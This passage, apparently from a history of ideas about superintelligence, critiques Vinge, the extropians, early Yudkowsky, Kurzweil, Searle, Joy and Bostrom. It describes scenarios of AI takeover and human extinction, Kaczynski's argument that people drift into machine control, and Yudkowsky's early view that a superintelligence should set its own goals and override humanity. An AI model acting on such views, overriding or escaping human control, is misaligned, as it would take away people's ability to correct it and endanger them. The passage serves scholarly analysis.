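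Vinge did not estimate how much ability a machine would lose by following safety rules, and "clearly inferior" could describe a small loss or a large one. Drexler wanted the democracies to have a comfortable lead so that they would have time to be careful. Some rules might even make a machine more useful, because one that ignores its owner's requests does him little good.

Vinge's argument about competition is also in tension with his argument about control. He argued that governments would race because the winner would gain a great advantage. But if nobody can control the machine, the winner will not keep that advantage for long, and a government that believed Vinge would have a good reason not to win. The race makes sense if the competitors do not believe him, or if they profit from many useful, controllable machines along the way and cannot tell which step will be the last. That is quite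 plausible, and it fits Drexler's point that AI would develop in small steps. But it makes the outcome depend partly on what people believe, whereas Vinge had said that progress would continue even if every government were "in deadly fear of it".

### The willing slave and the Meta-Golden Rule

Vinge found the rescue claim appealing, although he could not believe it. He called Asimov's dream "a wonderful one" and described a willing slave, a thousand times more capable than its owner in every way, that could satisfy every safe wish and still have 99.9 per cent of its time free. He added "whatever that means" after "safe wish", which is roughly the difficulty Wiener had found in "The Monkey's Paw". People would live in a universe they never really understood, full of "benevolent gods", though he admitted that one of his wishes might be to become one. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993),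 the slightly changed version published in *Whole Earth Review*, keeps the objection to built-in rules but leaves out the slave.

Vinge thought the real outcome could be much worse, and extinction was not the possibility that frightened him most. He expected that machines with human-level abilities would still be useful as parts of larger systems. Some might do nothing but process signals. Others might be very human but so single-minded that people in 1993 would have put them in a mental hospital. These machines might be the nearest thing to humanity left. This is a useful warning for anyone who hopes, as Moravec did, that machine successors will preserve what matters in human beings, because they could keep human abilities and lose most of the rest of human life.

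If people could not control superhuman machines, they would have to hope the machines treated them kindly. Vinge recalled Good's "Meta-Golden Rule," which he paraphrased as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." He had heard of it in the 1960s but could not find the source, so he asked readers for help in his notes. Most of his friends did not believe in the rule, because it is hard to say what a superior being would gain by following it.

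An intelligence explosion might give machines a reason to treat people well. Each machine would expect a more intelligent one to replace it, and might follow a rule of treating less intelligent beings well in the hope that its successor would do the same. This works only if the successor cares how the machine behaved and expects a successor of its own. The last machine would have nothing to gain by being kind. If the one before it knew this, it would have no reason to be kind either, and the same reasoning would apply back to the first. The rule is safer if nobody knows which machine will be the last, and safer still if the machines are kind for other reasons.

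Vinge thought that if people could follow the rule themselves, that would be some evidence that such kindness is plausible. By that test, people's poor treatment of most farm animals makes it seem less plausible.

### Intelligence amplification

Vinge put more hope in intelligence amplification, which means reaching superhuman ability by linking people with computers instead of building a separate machine mind. He thought it was probably much easier than AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in making a human mind. He believed a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test.

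Vinge also proposed letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments. Programs could already beat almost every human player, but he thought hardly anyone had explored what a person could do with a program's help. I. J. Good had suggested such a partnership in 1965. Garry Kasparov played a match of this kind in 1998, and for some years a human partner could still improve on a program playing alone. Programs are now so strong that a human partner usually adds very little. If other kinds of work go the same way, intelligence amplification would give people a part in the transition but might not keep them useful after it.

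Vinge also wanted better decision-support systems, the programs that managers use to compare options. He thought they had become too much like oracles, and that users should guide the program as much as it informs them. This would correct a weakness in Good's United Nations oracle, which gives advice that people can only accept or refuse. But users can guide a program only while they understand the problem well enough to notice the program's mistakes.

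Moravec had used Cairns-Smith's theory that life began with crystals to describe machines replacing people. Vinge cited the same theory as a precedent for cooperation, with new life growing out of old. The theory fits Moravec's purpose better, because living things eventually stopped needing the crystals.

Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be clearly safer than AI, but in the end he was sure only that it might "give us more options". One of his reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge also thought that millions of years of evolution had taught people to see competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might be kinder than an amplified human one. This reverses the usual hope that a superintelligence that began as a human mind would keep human sympathies.

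In Vinge's best case, human beings would become their own successors. Those who chose to stay as they were would be treated kindly, and might even appear to be "masters of godlike slaves". Anyone who wanted to live for ever would have to keep growing, because a mind of fixed size would resemble a tape loop after a few thousand years. Vinge doubted that a being that had grown for long enough would feel much sympathy for the person it had once been.

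## The extropians and the young Eliezer Yudkowsky, 1988 to 2000

Some of Vinge's readers were willing to keep growing for ever. In 1988 Max More, a British philosophy student who had moved to California, started the journal *Extropy* with Tom Bell, and in 1991 their circle started a mailing list. They called themselves extropians, after "extropy", their word for the opposite of entropy, meaning growth in intelligence, order and vitality. Members of the list discussed Moravec's, Drexler's and Vinge's ideas together. Several people who later wrote about the risks of superintelligence argued there in the 1990s, including Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was a teenager when he joined.

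In the early 1990s More listed five principles: boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. He wanted people to accept no natural limit on their lifespan or intelligence, and to improve themselves through reason and technology. The extropians took the idea of spontaneous order from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Such order arises, as market prices do, when people deal freely with one another and nobody plans the result. Extropians would therefore hope to become superintelligent themselves rather than have a superintelligence look after them.

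The extropians were transhumanists, people who want technology to take human beings beyond their biological limits. *“Staring into the Singularity” and Other Posthuman Tales* (Taillandier, 2021) distinguishes three transhumanist futures, the Promethean, the spontaneous and the scalar. It also describes three liberal ideas of what drives history, which seem to match the three futures in order: the unlimited freedom of individuals who remake themselves with technology, the market's ability to organise knowledge, and the rational adding-up of individual interests over the long term. On this reading, More's self-transformation is Promethean, and his fifth principle belongs to the spontaneous future.

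### The debate of 1998

In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson complained that conversations about the Singularity seldom stayed on one topic long enough to examine it. In 1998 he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did. Those who did not included Good, Moravec, Drexler and Minsky. Vinge answered the comments, and from 6 to 20 September anyone on the extropians' list could join in.

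The science-fiction writer David Brin came closest to Good's claim about survival. Brin wrote that the means of mass destruction were spreading to ever smaller groups, so people were doomed unless they quickly became saner and wiser. He believed a Singularity was very likely because "the alternative is simply too awful to accept," though the awfulness of a danger is not evidence that anything will remove it.

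More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He thought a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of people and companies, and would have to wait for the results of experiments, so it would speed up the economy without transforming the world overnight.

Bostrom objected to Vinge's claim that nobody can know what lies beyond the Singularity. If that were true, he argued, people would have no reason to try to make it turn out well, because they couldn't foresee the effects of their actions. The same reasoning counts against the rescue claim, since nobody can promise that a completely unpredictable machine will save anyone.

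Vinge narrowed his position to two claims: that superhuman intelligence was plausible if progress continued, and that progress after it would be harder to understand than progress before. He still thought a very sudden change was the most likely outcome. The second most likely, he thought, was that no Singularity would happen, because programmers might never learn to manage very complex software. Hanson, who had hoped for a claim definite enough to test, admitted that he had been wrong to expect one.

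### Hanson on sudden growth

Hanson's own comment addressed Vinge's version of the intelligence explosion. He pointed out that computers had made engineers much more capable for decades without accelerating Moore's law, the steady doubling of computer power, because their design tasks had also become harder. He also argued that if better minds make some kinds of work cheaper, world output jumps once and need not grow faster afterwards.

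Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, asked what it would take for the economy to grow extremely fast. In his model, people devote a share *s* of the world's capital, including human skills, to making more capital. They will invest more only if the return rises on the worst project that anybody still thinks worth funding. With his figures for 1995, that return has to be 1.6 per cent divided by (0.5 − *s*). The 1.6 per cent is the rate at which people discount the future, 3 per cent, minus population growth of 1.4 per cent. The 0.5 is the fraction of a project's benefit that goes to its investor, which he set "somewhat arbitrarily".

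| Share of capital used to make more capital | Yearly return on the worst project | Yearly growth in consumption per person |
|---|---|---|
| 34% (Hanson's estimate for 1995) | 10% | 2% |
| 45% | 32% | 13% |
| 49% | 160% | 77% |

Growth rises without limit as the share approaches 50 per cent, so the model allows an economic singularity. But a singularity would require a technology that makes even the worst project on Earth extremely profitable. Hanson thought bottlenecks made it unlikely that any single invention would do this. Free electricity, for example, would make little difference to the economy at first, because most of what customers pay is for delivery. He estimated that the share had risen from 7 per cent in 1750 to 34 per cent in 1995, and that if the trend continued the economy would reach the fast mode in about a century and a half.

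A superintelligence might be the exception, because it could replace nearly every kind of skilled labour at once, though it would still have to wait for factories and building permits. Hanson also assumed that future investors would be about as patient as evolution has made people. Machines that owned capital might accept much lower returns, in which case his forecast would fail.

Hanson told the list that supporters of a singularity had neither made clear what it was nor given a coherent argument for it, but he did not deny that one would happen. During the debate he had drafted a paper that came close to predicting one. In *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, Hanson (2000) announced a revised version. The paper divides economic history into hunting, farming and industry, and finds that farming and industry each grew over a hundred times faster than the stage before. If another such change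 followed the same pattern, it would arrive within a century and the economy would then double in weeks. Two past transitions are limited evidence for a third, and the pattern doesn't explain what would cause it.

### Four years to infinity

By the second week of the debate, Yudkowsky seemed to be the only person on the list willing to defend sudden, very rapid growth. In *Human AI to superhuman*, Hanson (1998) asked him to state his theory concisely and say which historical comparisons he would accept. The next day Hanson turned to Yudkowsky's essay *Staring into the Singularity*, which he called the closest thing to a coherent argument he had seen.

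In the passage Hanson quoted, Yudkowsky observed that computer speeds double every two years because researchers work to make them faster. Once computers as capable as humans do this research, the next doubling takes two years. The computers then think twice as fast, so the doubling after that takes one year, and the next takes six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on adds up to four years, at which point computing power would be infinite. Yudkowsky called this pessimistic because it assumed that only the speed of thought improved, not its quality.

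Hanson replied that if hardware progress depended on the total amount of thinking in the world, it should have sped up long ago as the human population grew. If it depended on hardware researchers' thinking, it should have sped up as their numbers grew, but it had not sped up in proportion. He didn't expect doubling the number of researchers to double the pace.

Yudkowsky's sum also assumes that every part of the work speeds up. Suppose half of the original two years is spent thinking and half building and testing chips, which takes a year however fast the designers think. The first ten doublings then take about 12 years, and the pace never exceeds one doubling a year. Computers would still be about a thousand times faster after those 12 years, but their speed would not become infinite.

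A later version of the essay put the date at 2021. Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, quoted the argument and compared it with a joke forecast that Elvis impersonators would make up a third of the world's population by 2019. The comparison is a little unfair, because Yudkowsky gave a reason for the curve to steepen rather than simply extending it.

### An interim meaning of life

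Yudkowsky was 17 when he published the essay. In *Sites*, a message announcing it, Yudkowsky (1996) summed up its "Interim Meaning Of Life" as "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" He expected superintelligence to end death and suffering, which made creating it morally urgent. Roughly 150,000 people die every day, so if he was right, more than 50 million people would die for each year of delay. In *Dreams of Transcendence*, Yudkowsky (1999) described the Singularity as humanity's best hope, offering freedom from pain and "endless growth for every human being".

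He had a deeper reason for haste, which he set out in his comment for Hanson's debate:

1. There may be an ultimate good, a truth about what anyone ought to do.
2. People have not discovered it.
3. Superintelligences would be better at discovering it, more likely to be influenced by it and better equipped to bring it about.
4. Until somebody knows what the ultimate good is, people should therefore aim to create superintelligence.

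Good had suggested in 1982 that people might ask a machine to solve the problems of ethics. Yudkowsky's machine would also act on the answer, whether or not people liked it. He warned readers that his first allegiance was "to the Singularity, not humanity". He wrote that if superintelligences exterminated somebody, their reasons would be so good that the victim would agree with them, were he intelligent enough to understand.

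In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) wrote that he had once assumed ethical superintelligences would let him survive and become one of them. He was still sure they would be ethical, but no longer sure that this ruled out "taking us apart for spare atoms". He thought some generation would eventually have to choose between the Singularity and extinction, and that it might not be so terrible if humanity died "giving birth to something greater". Moravec had promised that the machines would carry on human culture, but Yudkowsky did not require them to do so.

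The third step of his argument is by far the weakest, because a machine could know the truth about morality, if there is one, and not care. Bostrom made this point in the same debate. He wrote that a superintelligence might have no purpose except to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible, and he thought it a mistake to expect any sufficiently intelligent being to drop such a goal for a worthier one. Yudkowsky's confidence that superintelligent machines would be ethical is also hard to reconcile with his 1996 announcement, in which he promised to drive home "the utter incomprehensibility of beings smarter than human".

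Yudkowsky saw some of the danger, conceding that he could be "suicidally wrong" if morality is arbitrary and depends on evolution and the observer. But he rejected Good's 1959 advice to give machines the aim of serving human beings. He argued that a machine might reinterpret "serve" or "humans" until the order meant something terrible, so programmers should impose no fixed goals and let it derive its goals by reasoning. He expected a machine whose reasoning went wrong to lose its reasons for acting and become inert. However, people who reason badly seldom stop acting, and he gave little reason to expect machines to differ.

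This outlook does not fit easily into any of the three futures in Taillandier's study, though the study takes its title from Yudkowsky's essay. As in the scalar future, Yudkowsky judged everything by a single long-term good. But he did not want to add up individual interests, because he thought the ultimate good might override them all.

### Outracing nanotechnology

Yudkowsky (1999) turned the interim meaning of life into a project in *The Plan to Singularity*, which he revised until 2001. He thought nanotechnology was the technology most likely to wipe out the human race, and that a war fought with it might come before superintelligence. Drexler had wanted fast machines to design a shield against such weapons, but Yudkowsky wanted the superintelligence itself to be the protection. He defined success as the existence of at least one superhuman mind "with enough power to prevent catastrophe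 and take the next step", which gives the machine the role of ruler, at least in an emergency.

He set a target of 2010, and preferably 2005. He stressed that this was a deadline for beating more destructive technologies and not a prediction. The method was a "seed AI", a program initially less intelligent than a human that would redesign itself, then use its greater intelligence to redesign itself again. He did not think a small private team could write one in time, so the plan recruited the software industry:

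1. Volunteers develop the basic AI design as open-source software, which anybody may use and improve.
2. Businesses adopt it because it makes programs cheaper to write and debug.
3. Their money and effort improve the AI, especially its ability to work on computer code.
4. A research project uses these advances to build the seed AI and runs it on rented supercomputers.

The second step was shrewd, because a tool that improves programs also brings its developers closer to a program that improves itself. Companies would pay for the research without having to share its purpose.

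Yudkowsky's plan gave the public little say. He expected many people to react badly to the idea, and hoped for "no interference from politicians". If a government tried to restrict the work, he would move it to Australia or China, and if necessary continue underground with anonymous contributors. He was in effect proposing to organise the private builders Fredkin had feared.

Whether it made sense to race to build a superintelligence depends on what counts as failure. If nanotechnological war has a 2 per cent chance of destroying humanity each year, waiting ten years adds an 18 per cent risk of destruction by war. If a superintelligence built today would have a 50 per cent chance of destroying humanity, waiting still improves humanity's chances as long as the extra work reduces that risk to less than about 39 per cent. Yudkowsky defined failure as any event that sterilised the Earth and destroyed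 all intelligent life in the solar system. This definition leaves out most of the comparison, because a superintelligence that killed everyone and survived would not count as a failure. He added that most supporters wanted to share the Singularity with as much of humanity as possible, and that billions of deaths in a war would probably be a partial failure.

Some of the commentators in Hanson's debate had already given reasons for caution. The Swedish transhumanist Anders Sandberg doubted that one group could get too far ahead to be stopped, since even nuclear weapons had not given the United States lasting control over other countries. Vinge thought a slow transition would be far safer. He imagined two states racing to build a superintelligence and both taking very big risks in the last hours, and wrote that this "might be a real extinction event".

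*The Plan to Singularity* also proposed a nonprofit Singularity Institute to pay for the first prototype, support the volunteers and fund the final seed AI. The institute's supporters would be Singularitarians, whom *The Singularitarian Principles* defines as friends of the Singularity. Yudkowsky expected the institute to employ one or two full-time developers at first and a couple of dozen people once it had a major sponsor. He expected most of the money to come eventually from Silicon Valley millionaires.

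The institute was founded in July 2000, a few years before Yudkowsky decided that his early faith in ethical superintelligence had been a serious mistake. In a note added to the plan, he wrote that much of it was now obsolete because a better understanding of seed AI might make the job cheaper. The institute now intended to have a private research team design the seed AI in three stages, rather than work in the open or create an industry first.

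## Ray Kurzweil's merger of humans and machines, and its critics, 1999 to 2001

While Yudkowsky was planning a superintelligence that would protect people, the American inventor Ray Kurzweil expected people to become superintelligent themselves. Kurzweil had built a reading machine for the blind and an electronic keyboard that sounded like a grand piano. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (Kurzweil, 1999), he argued that computers would overtake the human brain early in the twenty-first century. He predicted that people would keep up by putting computers into their heads, and would eventually move their minds out of their brains. Moravec had already published much of this, but Kurzweil added a law of history that he believed made it inevitable.

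### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by about 2020, when the insulating layers in a transistor would be only a few atoms thick. To forecast the rest of the century, he needed a more general law behind it. He called this the law of accelerating returns and stated it as "As order exponentially increases, time exponentially speeds up". By "time speeds up" he meant that the gaps between important events get shorter. By "order" he meant information that fits a purpose, as an animal's DNA fits the purpose of survival. His reasoning runs as follows:

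1. An evolutionary process keeps a record of what has worked, in DNA or in writing, and builds on it.
2. Some of its products improve the process itself, as sexual reproduction did for living things and computer-aided design did for computers.
3. Order therefore grows exponentially, and important events come closer together.
4. Technology continues evolution by other means, so it follows the same law.
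5. Computing does too, so when one kind of circuit reaches its limits, another will take over.

As evidence for the last step, Kurzweil plotted 49 calculating machines from 1900 to 1998 by the number of calculations per second that $1,000 would buy. The number doubled about every three years until 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the late 1990s. This growth continued as engineers moved from mechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, individual transistors and chips. It is the best part of his case, although he chose the machines himself, and four changes of technology are a small sample from which to predict a fifth.

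The general law is much weaker. Von Neumann had warned in 1949 that ideas about growing complication would stay vague until somebody defined complication correctly, and Kurzweil gave no unit for measuring order. The list of important events also depends on who writes it. If a writer gives a hundred million years of fish a single entry, but gives the telegraph, the bicycle and the sewing machine of the nineteenth century one each, history will appear to speed up.

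Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, complained that people had always expected the future to be much like their present. He predicted in the abstract that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the current rate, though a "year of progress" is no easier to measure than order. One can get that figure by assuming that the rate doubles every decade and counting each decade at the rate reached by its end. The ten decades then bring 20, 40, 80 and so on up to 10,240 years of progress, for a total of 20,460.

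Kurzweil knew that exponential growth usually stops. Rabbits that reach a new country, for example, multiply until they run short of food or meet a predator. He argued that an evolutionary process needs only its own growing order and the chaos around it, and that both are unlimited. But computers also need factories, electricity and customers who will pay for them, which his law of accelerating returns leaves out.

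### From cheap computing to a mind

Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 20 million billion calculations a second, based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. In 1997, $2,000 worth of specialised chips could perform about 2 billion. If that figure doubled every year, it would match his estimate for the brain by 2020, after 23 doublings.

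The forecast does not depend much on the estimate of the brain's computing power. Kurzweil noted that other estimates were up to 1,000 times lower, but ten yearly doublings cover a factor of 1,000, so an error that large would move the date by only ten years. The rate of doubling matters more. If each doubling took two years, the same 23 doublings would take 46 years. In January 1999, a subscriber to the extropians' list who had heard Kurzweil speak in San Francisco questioned the rate, saying that 50 more yearly doublings was a lot to assume when Kurzweil counted only 32 so far.

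Kurzweil thought that producing a mind would require copying the brain's methods as well as having enough computing power. Researchers could, for example, freeze the brain of somebody who had just died and scan it in very thin slices. They would study each region until they understood how it processed information, then build a faster version. The company Synaptics had already made a chip that imitated the early stages of vision.

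The largest gap in Kurzweil's forecast is that he could draw a price curve for computing, and perhaps for brain scanning, but had no such curve for understanding what the scans showed. The early stages of vision are also among the easiest brain functions to study, because researchers know the input and can guess what the cells do with it.

Kurzweil expected a machine that reached human level to "necessarily roar past it". Its circuits would be at least a million times faster than neurons, and it could immediately share whatever it learned with other machines. He thought his law of accelerating returns ruled out stopping this, for much the same competitive reasons that Moravec and Vinge had given.

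### What the merger would save people from

In Kurzweil's account, the merger begins with medicine and proceeds in steps, so nobody has to make a single decision to become a machine. He described patients with advanced Parkinson's disease who came into a French clinic on stretchers, unable to move. When the doctor switched on electrodes in their brains, they got up and walked. Later implants would replace failing memory, then improve the memory and reasoning of healthy people. Meanwhile, tiny machines would rebuild people's bodies with stronger cells. Eventually, people would upload their whole minds.

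Kurzweil wrote that "We will be software, not hardware", so a person could survive the loss of any particular body or computer. A person could then become immortal by making frequent backups. He also expected the new technology to end poverty and disease, as Good had hoped in 1962 that his machines would.

Kurzweil also thought the merger would save people from becoming useless. He argued that automation eliminates low-skill jobs and creates more skilled ones. Education had let workers keep up so far, but the most skilled jobs would eventually be beyond any unaided human, and people could then keep up only by merging with their technology. The merger would be voluntary, as learning to read is now, but he expected that by 2099 people without implants would be unable to hold a meaningful conversation with people who had them.

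In 1965 Good wanted the human race to survive, which it can do even though each of its members dies. Kurzweil instead promised survival to individuals, and was prepared to put the race at risk. In the book he argues with an imaginary reader called Molly, telling her that he values the new technology mainly as a way to expand the mind, which he considers "an essential spiritual quest". When she asks whether people are to risk the survival of the human race for this, he answers, "Yeah, basically."

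Kurzweil was less sure that an uploaded person survives. Molly raises the same difficulty that Moravec's surgery does, since a scan that leaves her brain intact seems to save only a copy. Kurzweil called this "a little glitch" that somebody would probably solve. Gradual replacement avoids having two Mollys at once, but it does not explain why a copy made gradually should count as her if a copy made by scanning does not.

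Kurzweil later applied the idea to his father, a musician who died in 1970. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his claim that a re-created version would be "more like my father than my father would be" if he had lived. The claim makes some sense, because his father would have changed a good deal in fifty years, while a copy might stay close to the man his son remembers. But it concerns only how the copy would seem to the son, and gives no reason to think that the father would be alive again.

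### Searle on the uploaded person

In April 1999, Searle reviewed the book in The New York Review of Books. He granted all of Kurzweil's predictions about the power of computers for the sake of argument, but denied that this power would make them conscious.

Searle's example was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that had beaten the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Searle imagined a man who knows nothing about chess, locked in a room with a rule book. People hand him symbols that represent positions on a board. He looks up each set of symbols in the book and hands back the symbols it specifies. If the book is good enough, he wins without knowing that he is playing a game. Searle argued that a computer running a program is in the same situation, so the program by itself cannot give it any understanding.

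Searle also accused Kurzweil of confusing a simulation with the real thing. A perfect computer model of a stomach cannot digest a pizza, and Searle saw no more reason to expect a computer model of a brain to be conscious. If he is right, an uploaded Molly might talk and make plans exactly as Molly did without being conscious, in which case uploading would not have saved her.

Kurzweil replied in The New York Review of Books the next month that a well-designed artificial stomach would digest the pizza. He meant devices that do the brain's work, not models of it. He also thought Searle was looking for understanding in the wrong place. "I understand English, but none of my neurons do," he wrote, and he argued that the man in Searle's room is likewise only one part of a system that includes the rule book and the man's notes.

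Searle answered that doing the brain's work could mean either behaving like a conscious person or being one. He said a pocket calculator does arithmetic better than he does, but without the conscious thoughts he has while doing it. He added that the man in the Chinese room cannot get from the symbols to their meaning, and that the whole system has no way to do so either.

The systems reply is a good one, because a whole can have abilities that its parts lack. It shows that Searle's example leaves open whether the system understands. The stomach comparison helps Kurzweil less, because anyone can check whether a pizza has been digested, while Moravec's button provided no such check for consciousness. Kurzweil himself wrote that objective measurement cannot penetrate subjective experience, so by his own account no doctor could find out whether an upload had saved the patient.

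Searle's objection also does not rule out every part of the merger. He saw no reason in principle why engineers could not build a conscious brain from different materials, provided it had a biological brain's power to cause consciousness. Implants with that power might preserve a person even if a program on an ordinary computer would not. Nobody knows which physical features of the brain an implant would have to copy.

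Moravec (1999), in *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil*, called Searle's argument "hoary" and thought it rested on old philosophical intuitions that the new sciences of mind contradicted. Kurzweil wrote a longer reply for a book in 2001, and Amara Angelica posted extracts to the extropians' list. In it he argued that Searle's reasoning would show that the human brain has no understanding either. Searle could answer that people know from their own experience that brains are conscious but have no such knowledge about computers.

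### Joy and the danger of drifting

In the autumn of 1998, Searle was sitting in a hotel bar with Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, when Kurzweil came over. Kurzweil and Searle resumed an argument about whether robots could be conscious. Joy was more struck that an inventor he respected expected such robots soon. Kurzweil gave him part of the unpublished book, which made him more uneasy. Joy (2000) explained why in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, published in *Wired* that April.

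One passage troubled him more than any other. Kurzweil had quoted it at length, and readers had to turn the page to learn that it came from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and seriously injured a friend of Joy's. Joy considered Kaczynski criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning, which runs as follows:

1. Suppose that machines can do everything better than people can.
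2. People let machines make more and more decisions, because the machines' decisions bring better results.
3. Society becomes so complicated that people can no longer make the necessary decisions intelligently.
4. Switching the machines off would then amount to suicide, so the machines are in effective control, although nobody gave them power and they did not seize it.

Kaczynski also considered what would happen if people kept control of the machines. He thought a small elite would run the large ones and would no longer need anyone else's work. The elite might kill everyone else, persuade them to have fewer children, or keep them as contented as domestic animals.

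Kaczynski's argument does not require a machine with a will, so Samuel's reply to Wiener does not answer it. But it assumes that people let their own skills disappear. A hospital could have its doctors work without the machine one day a week so that they could manage if they had to switch it off. That would be expensive and some patients might die as a result, so a hospital that competed for patients might not do it. Cade's point about rivalry therefore gives a reason for the drift into dependence, one that Kaczynski's passage leaves out.

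Kurzweil agreed that people already depended on computers, though not yet on intelligent ones. The merger he predicted would happen much like Kaczynski's drift, with people taking one sensible step after another, seeing no obvious place to stop, and ending up somewhere they might have refused to go at the start. When Joy raised his worries with the computer designer Danny Hillis, Hillis said that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them, which may be true, though people can also get used to things that are bad for them.

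Joy's second argument was that robots, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could produce things that copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Like Drexler, he thought these technologies would be harder to control than nuclear weapons, because they might require only knowledge, which small groups could obtain and companies were producing for profit. The same knowledge could be used for medicine or for harm, since someone who could design a tiny machine to destroy cancer cells would know much of what was needed to design one that destroyed healthy cells.

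Joy doubted that defences would help. He thought Drexler's shield might attack living things by mistake, as an immune system sometimes attacks its own body, so he wanted people to give up the most dangerous research. Joy was probably too worried about accidents. He quoted Drexler's 1986 warning about runaway replicators, but not the 1990 afterword in which Drexler called deliberate abuse the real danger.

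### Kurzweil's answers on danger

Kurzweil had dealt with many of these points in the book. He wrote that self-replicating machines could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and that deliberate use was a greater threat than accidents. He argued that accidents could be avoided, pointing to the very reliable software in hospitals and aircraft and to the tens of thousands of nuclear weapons that had never exploded in error, but he admitted that this argument was "not entirely convincing".

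He described tiny defensive machines that would fight hostile replicators. They would have to multiply at least as fast as the attackers, and he conceded that the battle could do a lot of damage. Defenders that doubled as fast as the attackers but started 20 doublings late would always be outnumbered by about a million to one. People would therefore have to design and deploy the defence before anybody used the weapon.

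Kurzweil thought the benefits of technology were too large to give up. He accepted Kaczynski's claim that people cannot keep the good parts of technology and discard the bad, because modern medicine depends on chemistry, physics, computing and a rich economy. This counts against Joy's proposal, but not decisively, since a country can have excellent hospitals without making anthrax. Kurzweil disagreed with Kaczynski only about whether the good outweighed the bad. He believed it did, but said he could not easily demonstrate this.

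Joy quotes Kurzweil as giving humanity "a better than even chance of making it through". Suppose that means 60 per cent, and that success would let everyone alive live indefinitely while failure would kill everyone. A man of 70 who cares only about his own life might reasonably accept those odds, because he will probably be dead in twenty years anyway. For the species it would be a terrible choice, because it carries a 40 per cent chance that no future generations will exist. Good wanted to build the machine so that the human race would survive, but on these assumptions the same goal would be a reason to wait.

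### Geraci's "Apocalyptic AI"

Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies, thinks that Moravec and Kurzweil took the structure of their hopes from Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world, such as 4 Ezra and the Book of Revelation. He developed this account of "Apocalyptic AI" in articles and a book between 2006 and 2010, and *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) summarises it.

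| Religious pattern | In Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|
| The world is divided into two opposed parts | Mind against body, software against hardware, machines against biology |
| Believers feel out of place in the world as it is | Brains learn slowly, and bodies die |
| A glorious new world will replace it | Intelligent computation spreads through the universe |
| The faithful receive new bodies | People upload their minds into machines |

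Geraci also compares Jesus's thousand-year reign on Earth, which comes before the final destruction in Revelation, with the belief that technology will first create a paradise for people and then do away with biological life. The comparison closely fits Moravec's prediction of a long human retirement followed by the takeover of the Earth. Kurzweil's language also supports Geraci, since he put "spiritual" in his title and began the book with a gambler who thinks he has arrived in heaven.

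The second row fits Kurzweil less well. Revelation describes a wicked world that only God can put right, but Kurzweil thought the world had been improving for two centuries and expected the improvement to speed up. He pointed out that life expectancy in North America and north-western Europe had doubled since the start of the Industrial Revolution. His future also has no last judgement, because a scanner would save good and wicked people alike. In the same symposium, Syed Mustafa Ali criticises Geraci for ignoring the history and politics of race and colonialism.

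A close likeness to Revelation would not show that Kurzweil's forecast is false. People hoped and prayed for the sick to recover long before antibiotics made some of those recoveries possible. The likeness also would not prove that he borrowed anything, since anyone who does not want to die may come to hope for a body that lasts. It is a reason to check his evidence carefully, because people are easily persuaded of what they want to believe. Anyone who dismissed Kurzweil's promise for sounding like Revelation would also have to dismiss Joy's warning. In Joy's essay, the last chance to regain control is "rapidly approaching" and humanity must change its ways or perish.

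## What existential-risk writers kept and changed, 2001 to 2008

Kurzweil gave humanity a better than even chance of surviving its own inventions and thought the risk worth taking. In 2001 Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had both argued about superintelligence on the extropians' mailing list, focused on that risk. They still expected a superintelligence to protect people from dangers they could not handle alone, but only if its designers gave it suitable goals beforehand. They thought a machine with the wrong goals might kill everybody.

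### Four kinds of disaster

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as one that could "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He sorted these risks into four kinds, and intelligent machines appear in each. He used "posthuman" to mean a society of beings with much greater abilities and much longer lives than people have now.

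| Kind | What happens | Where intelligent machines come in |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out fairly suddenly | A superintelligence has goals that lead it to wipe out humankind |
| Crunch | People live on but never become posthuman | Nobody manages to build the necessary technology |
| Shriek | A posthuman world arrives, but it is a very small part of what was possible and desirable | A superintelligence takes over and carries out faulty goals, or those of the few people who built it |
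| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation gradually loses the things people value | Machines and uploads compete until little else is left |

Bostrom listed eleven bangs in rough order of probability. Badly programmed superintelligence came fourth, after deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that the world is a computer simulation and somebody will switch it off.

The crunch revives something like Good's claim that survival depends on the machine. Bostrom wrote that without technology humanity would have no chance of avoiding an existential disaster, because permanent failure to develop counts as one. But his definition guarantees this result. Under it, people who lived contentedly for a million years with today's machines would still be victims of a disaster. Someone who doesn't especially want humanity to become posthuman has no reason to call that a disaster.

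The definition also fits the fourth bang awkwardly. A superintelligence that killed every human would itself be intelligent and would have come from Earth, so intelligent life would not obviously have ended. Moravec might have called this outcome a success. To call it a disaster, Bostrom needs the second half of his definition and has to show that a future run by machines could waste most of what was possible.

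### How successors could lose what people value

Bostrom took up this problem in an appendix, which he called a "suggestive narrative" and not a proof. Its main steps are these:

1. Uploads and machine minds can copy themselves almost at once, so they would evolve much faster than people do.
2. The activities that people value may not be the ones that pay best.
3. Those who spend resources on such "hobbies" therefore grow more slowly than rivals who do not.
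4. Unless somebody prevents it, the hobbyists lose ground and may die out.
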